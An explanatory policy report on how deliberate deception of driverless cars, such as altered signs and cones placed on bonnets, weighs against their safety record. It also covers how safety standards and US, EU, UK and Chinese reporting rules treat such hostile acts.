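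Most attacks would not seriously injure anyone, even if they fooled the car. If one attack in 100 led to a serious injury, it would take 4,200 attacks a year, or about 80 a week, to cancel the safety gain, and attacks on that scale would be hard to overlook.

Waymo's record includes about three serious-injury crashes from all causes, so attacks caused at most about three. During that period, people vandalized and obstructed the cars but, as far as anyone knows, didn't try to deceive them with crafted attacks. The estimate gives good reason to think that the present level of attack is far below break-even, but it doesn't show how long that will last.

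### What the estimate leaves out

A fleet ten times as large would avoid ten times as many crashes, so the break-even figure would rise to about 420 a year. Whether this gives more protection depends on where the extra cars go. If they drive the same streets, ten times as many cars pass each altered sign, and an attacker can reach the break-even figure by altering the same number of signs as before. If they go to new cities, the number of cars passing each sign doesn't change, so the attacker has to alter ten times as many signs.

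The estimate also treats attacks as separate events. Waymo's fleet had 4,488 cars in November 2026, and the break-even figure of 42 serious crashes a year is less than 1 per cent of that. An intruder who used a false software update to cause a serious crash in one car in 100 would cancel a year's safety gain in a day. Suppose such an attack had a 10 per cent chance of happening each year and would cause 420 serious crashes. It would cause an average of 42 a year, enough to cancel the safety gain, but there would be a 59 per cent chance of no such attack in five years. A clean record is therefore weak evidence about rare, very large attacks. Connected cars with human drivers face a similar danger, so only the difference in risk counts against driverless cars.

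Crash rates leave out some kinds of harm. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes a July 2026 letter in which NHTSA told developers that driverless cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. A patient could die because of such a delay without any crash. NHTSA was describing mistakes, but someone could cause the same delay on purpose by stopping a driverless car with a cone. Crash rates also leave out the fear passengers feel when strangers trap them in a car.

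An attack may harm different people from those the safer driving has protected. Waymo reports 87 fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than its benchmark, 56 fewer that injured cyclists and 36 fewer that injured motorcyclists, together about a fifth of the 841 injury crashes avoided. At 208 million miles a year, an attack that hid pedestrians from the cars would need to cause about 67 injury crashes a year to cancel the pedestrians' share of the gain. The overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82 to about 74 per cent. A city that looked only at the total could miss that driverless cars had stopped making pedestrians safer.

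### Standards for faults, blind spots and intruders

Since a crash record can't cover every danger, engineers also follow standards for designing and checking cars. These standards group dangers by cause, and an object that someone has shaped or painted to deceive a car does not fit neatly into any one category.

ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics and software, such as a broken sensor or a computer that crashes. When a car overlooks an altered traffic cone, every part may be working as designed, so the standard is of little help.

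ISO 21448, an international standard, deals with cars that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough, for example because the perception software misses a pedestrian in low sun. Engineers list and test the conditions that could trigger such errors, and search for ones they haven't thought of, until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The standard covers foreseeable misuse and advice from remote staff that could create a hazard. It excludes cybersecurity threats and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use". The second exclusion seems to be aimed at people who abuse a feature of their own car, so it is unclear whether it applies to a stranger who uses stickers to fool the car.

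If a lorry dents a traffic cone and an attacker 3D-prints another in the same odd shape, a self-driving car may miss both for the same reason. A team following ISO 21448 should look for cones like the dented one, and fixing that problem would also fix the car's failure to detect the printed one. But if the team classifies the printed cone as a security matter, it has no reason to search for shapes that only an attacker would produce.

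Under ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard, a team lists what an attacker might want to damage, identifies the possible routes, and rates each by impact and feasibility. One method rates feasibility by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attack requires. By that measure, putting a cone on a bonnet is extremely feasible, much more so than the attack on satellite positioning by Shen, Won and colleagues. This fits the sceptics' argument that attackers will prefer easy methods. However, the standard is mainly about a car's electronics. A team could treat the camera as a way in and a painted sign as an attack, or concentrate on the network and leave the sign to somebody else.

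In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, a maker must satisfy an approval authority that it manages cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. The regulation's list of threats includes forged satellite signals, but a printed sign isn't a signal in the same sense, so whether the regulation covers deceptive signs is open to interpretation. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, uses a fooled traffic-sign reader as an example in its work on AI in driving, which supports the view that they are covered.

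UL 4600 has the widest scope of these standards. It requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. That argument should cover deceptive objects because they can make the vehicle dangerous, whatever their cause. But UL 4600 sets no pass mark for resisting deception. A company could argue that such attacks are too rare to matter, and an assessor would have no reliable attack rate to check the claim against. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, directly addresses models that can fail when their input changes slightly, but it is guidance and does not set a test that every car must pass.

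### What US operators must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the main federal reporting duty. It took effect on 16 June 2025 and lasts three years from its issue that April. A company must report a crash if its driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact or during the crash. The report is due within five days if someone was killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist was struck, an airbag went off or a driverless car was towed.

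Companies report less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly. These reports cover crashes likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage, and those with less damage if the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Before the change, companies had to report any physical contact. If a driver deliberately bumps a stationary robotaxi, causing $800 of damage and no injuries, the federal data may now contain no record of it.

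The order covers crashes that a car contributed to without touching anything, so it would include a collision behind a robotaxi that braked for a fake sign. None of its criteria depends on whether someone caused the crash on purpose. Evidence of an attack would most likely appear in the company's written account of the crash, which the company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

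California's rules are broader. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced in April that companies must report system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles, as well as collisions and miles driven. Some requirements take effect in stages. The table compares how the different rules would probably apply to four hostile acts.

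| Hostile act | Federal order | California's rules | UN Regulation 155, where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cone on the bonnet stops a car, with no damage | No report | Probably, as an immobilised vehicle | Probably no report |
| A false sign makes a car brake hard, with no collision | No report | Probably, as hard braking | Depends on whether it counts as a cyberattack |
| An altered sign leads to a crash that puts someone in hospital | Report within five days | Report as a collision | Depends on whether it counts as a cyberattack |
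| An intruder enters the company's computers, with no crash | No report | Only if it causes a reportable failure | Report to the approval authority |

So operators have to report many effects of hostile acts, but neither the federal order nor the DMV's announcement sets out a separate duty to report the acts themselves. California's data could still help. Ten immobilised cars on one street in one evening would suggest that somebody was stopping them, and repeated hard braking at one junction might lead an investigator to a false sign. Under the federal order alone, neither pattern would appear unless cars crashed. (If a company concludes that an attack has exposed a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA under the separate law on recalls.)

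The California rules also give officials some ways to limit the harm. Emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. That could help around a hostile crowd if the cars still have a way out. Companies need to check that each order is genuine, since a false one could clear a district of robotaxis. The DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet and restrict where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. In November it barred Waymo from the state's freeways.

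### Federal rules still in preparation

NHTSA intends to make crash reporting permanent. It planned to publish a proposal in November 2025, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, but was still drafting one in July 2026, when it published *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). By then, its follow-up of crash reports since June 2025 had prompted seven recalls and contributed to seven formal investigations, which shows that the agency does find faults through the existing system, although that system was not built to find attackers.

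In March 2026, NHTSA also began work on the first federal performance standard for driverless cars. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that the standard will test "behavioral competencies" and that officials want to finish it before President Trump's term ends. US law requires such tests to be objective. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said a maker should be able to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle passes.

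A fixed test suits hazards such as school buses and roadworks better than it suits attacks. It could include an altered sign or a false lidar return, and would at least catch cars with no protection against known methods. But it would not show how a car copes with an attack that someone designs after reading the test. Lidar fingerprinting, for example, is a defence that failed against an attack tailored to it.

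A smaller proposal, which NHTSA made in October 2026, could affect how people treat driverless cars. It would set a standard for optional cyan lamps that show when a vehicle is driving itself. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) cites an international survey in which over 80 per cent of drivers wanted to be able to identify such vehicles, and the agency expects the lamps to help police and firefighters too. In a public comment quoted in Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*, Maxim Vovenko warned that drivers might cut in front of a car they knew would yield. The lamps would add little to this game of chicken for robotaxis, which people already recognise by their sensors and company names.

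Congress is also considering a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, which would replace the federal order with a national database and stop states from demanding crash reports that the database already covers, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*. California might still be able to require reports of hard braking and immobilised cars, because those events are not crashes. A separate bill would require makers of driverless lorries to present a safety case showing that their lorries are at least as safe as those with human drivers. A House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026).

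### The EU, the UK and China

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a global framework for driverless cars. The United States, China, Japan and Europe voted for it. The draft that NHTSA had sought comments on required manufacturers to run a safety management system, submit a safety case and monitor their cars after deployment. The framework consists of a UN regulation for countries that approve vehicles under UN rules and a global technical regulation that other countries can turn into national law. The United States and China are in the second group, so their votes alone do not bind companies there.

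The EU requires approval before a new type of driverless car goes on the road. Its 2022 regulation on automated driving systems requires authorities to check the maker's safety management and test the vehicle, and the maker to report safety-related events afterwards. UN Regulation 155, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, requires makers to report at least once a year on the results of their security monitoring, including new cyberattacks. Of these rules, this one is the closest to a general duty to report hostile acts, but the reports go to the authorities rather than to the public.

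Unlike the vehicle rules, the EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, and it requires high-risk AI systems to have measures against them. But the Act mostly leaves cars to vehicle law, so it does not directly require driverless cars to be protected against deceptive signs. The requirement will apply to cars only if the EU writes it into later vehicle rules.

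The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to find their causes rather than assign blame, so they could examine whether somebody had deceived a car. Much depends on detailed regulations, and the government planned to introduce the full system in the second half of 2027.

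China combines national standards with permits for particular cities. A compulsory national cybersecurity standard, GB 44495, has applied to new vehicle models since January 2026. In its guidelines, the Ministry of Transport also tells operators to keep at least 90 seconds of data from before a crash or system failure. This data should help investigators find a false sign near the scene, though 90 seconds may be too short to reveal a satellite attack that built up over two minutes. After the Wuhan outage, the authorities showed they could also stop companies from adding cars.

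### What outsiders may examine

Under US federal law, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not normally approve a design before sale. The exception is a car that doesn't meet existing standards, for instance because it has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA has let Zoox deploy up to 2,500 such robotaxis a year for two years, on terms the agency can change as the cars develop.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* proposed a voluntary federal programme that included independent assessment of companies' safety processes. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). UL 4600 also calls for an independent assessment, but US law does not require companies to follow it.

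Outside researchers have few ways to test how well a robotaxi resists deception. Wang, Xie and colleagues could drive ordinary commercial cars past altered signs on a car park roof, but nobody outside the company can buy a Waymo. Putting an altered sign on a public road to see how one reacts could hurt somebody and break the law. Outsiders can examine the published crash data, ride in the cars and test similar open-source software, but to test a complete robotaxi safely, they need the operator to lend them one.

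European approval authorities have more access, since they can test a vehicle and inspect its maker's documents before the vehicle goes into service. But they and the companies they appoint generally keep the technical details confidential, so outside researchers can't tell how thoroughly anyone has tested a particular car against deliberate deception.
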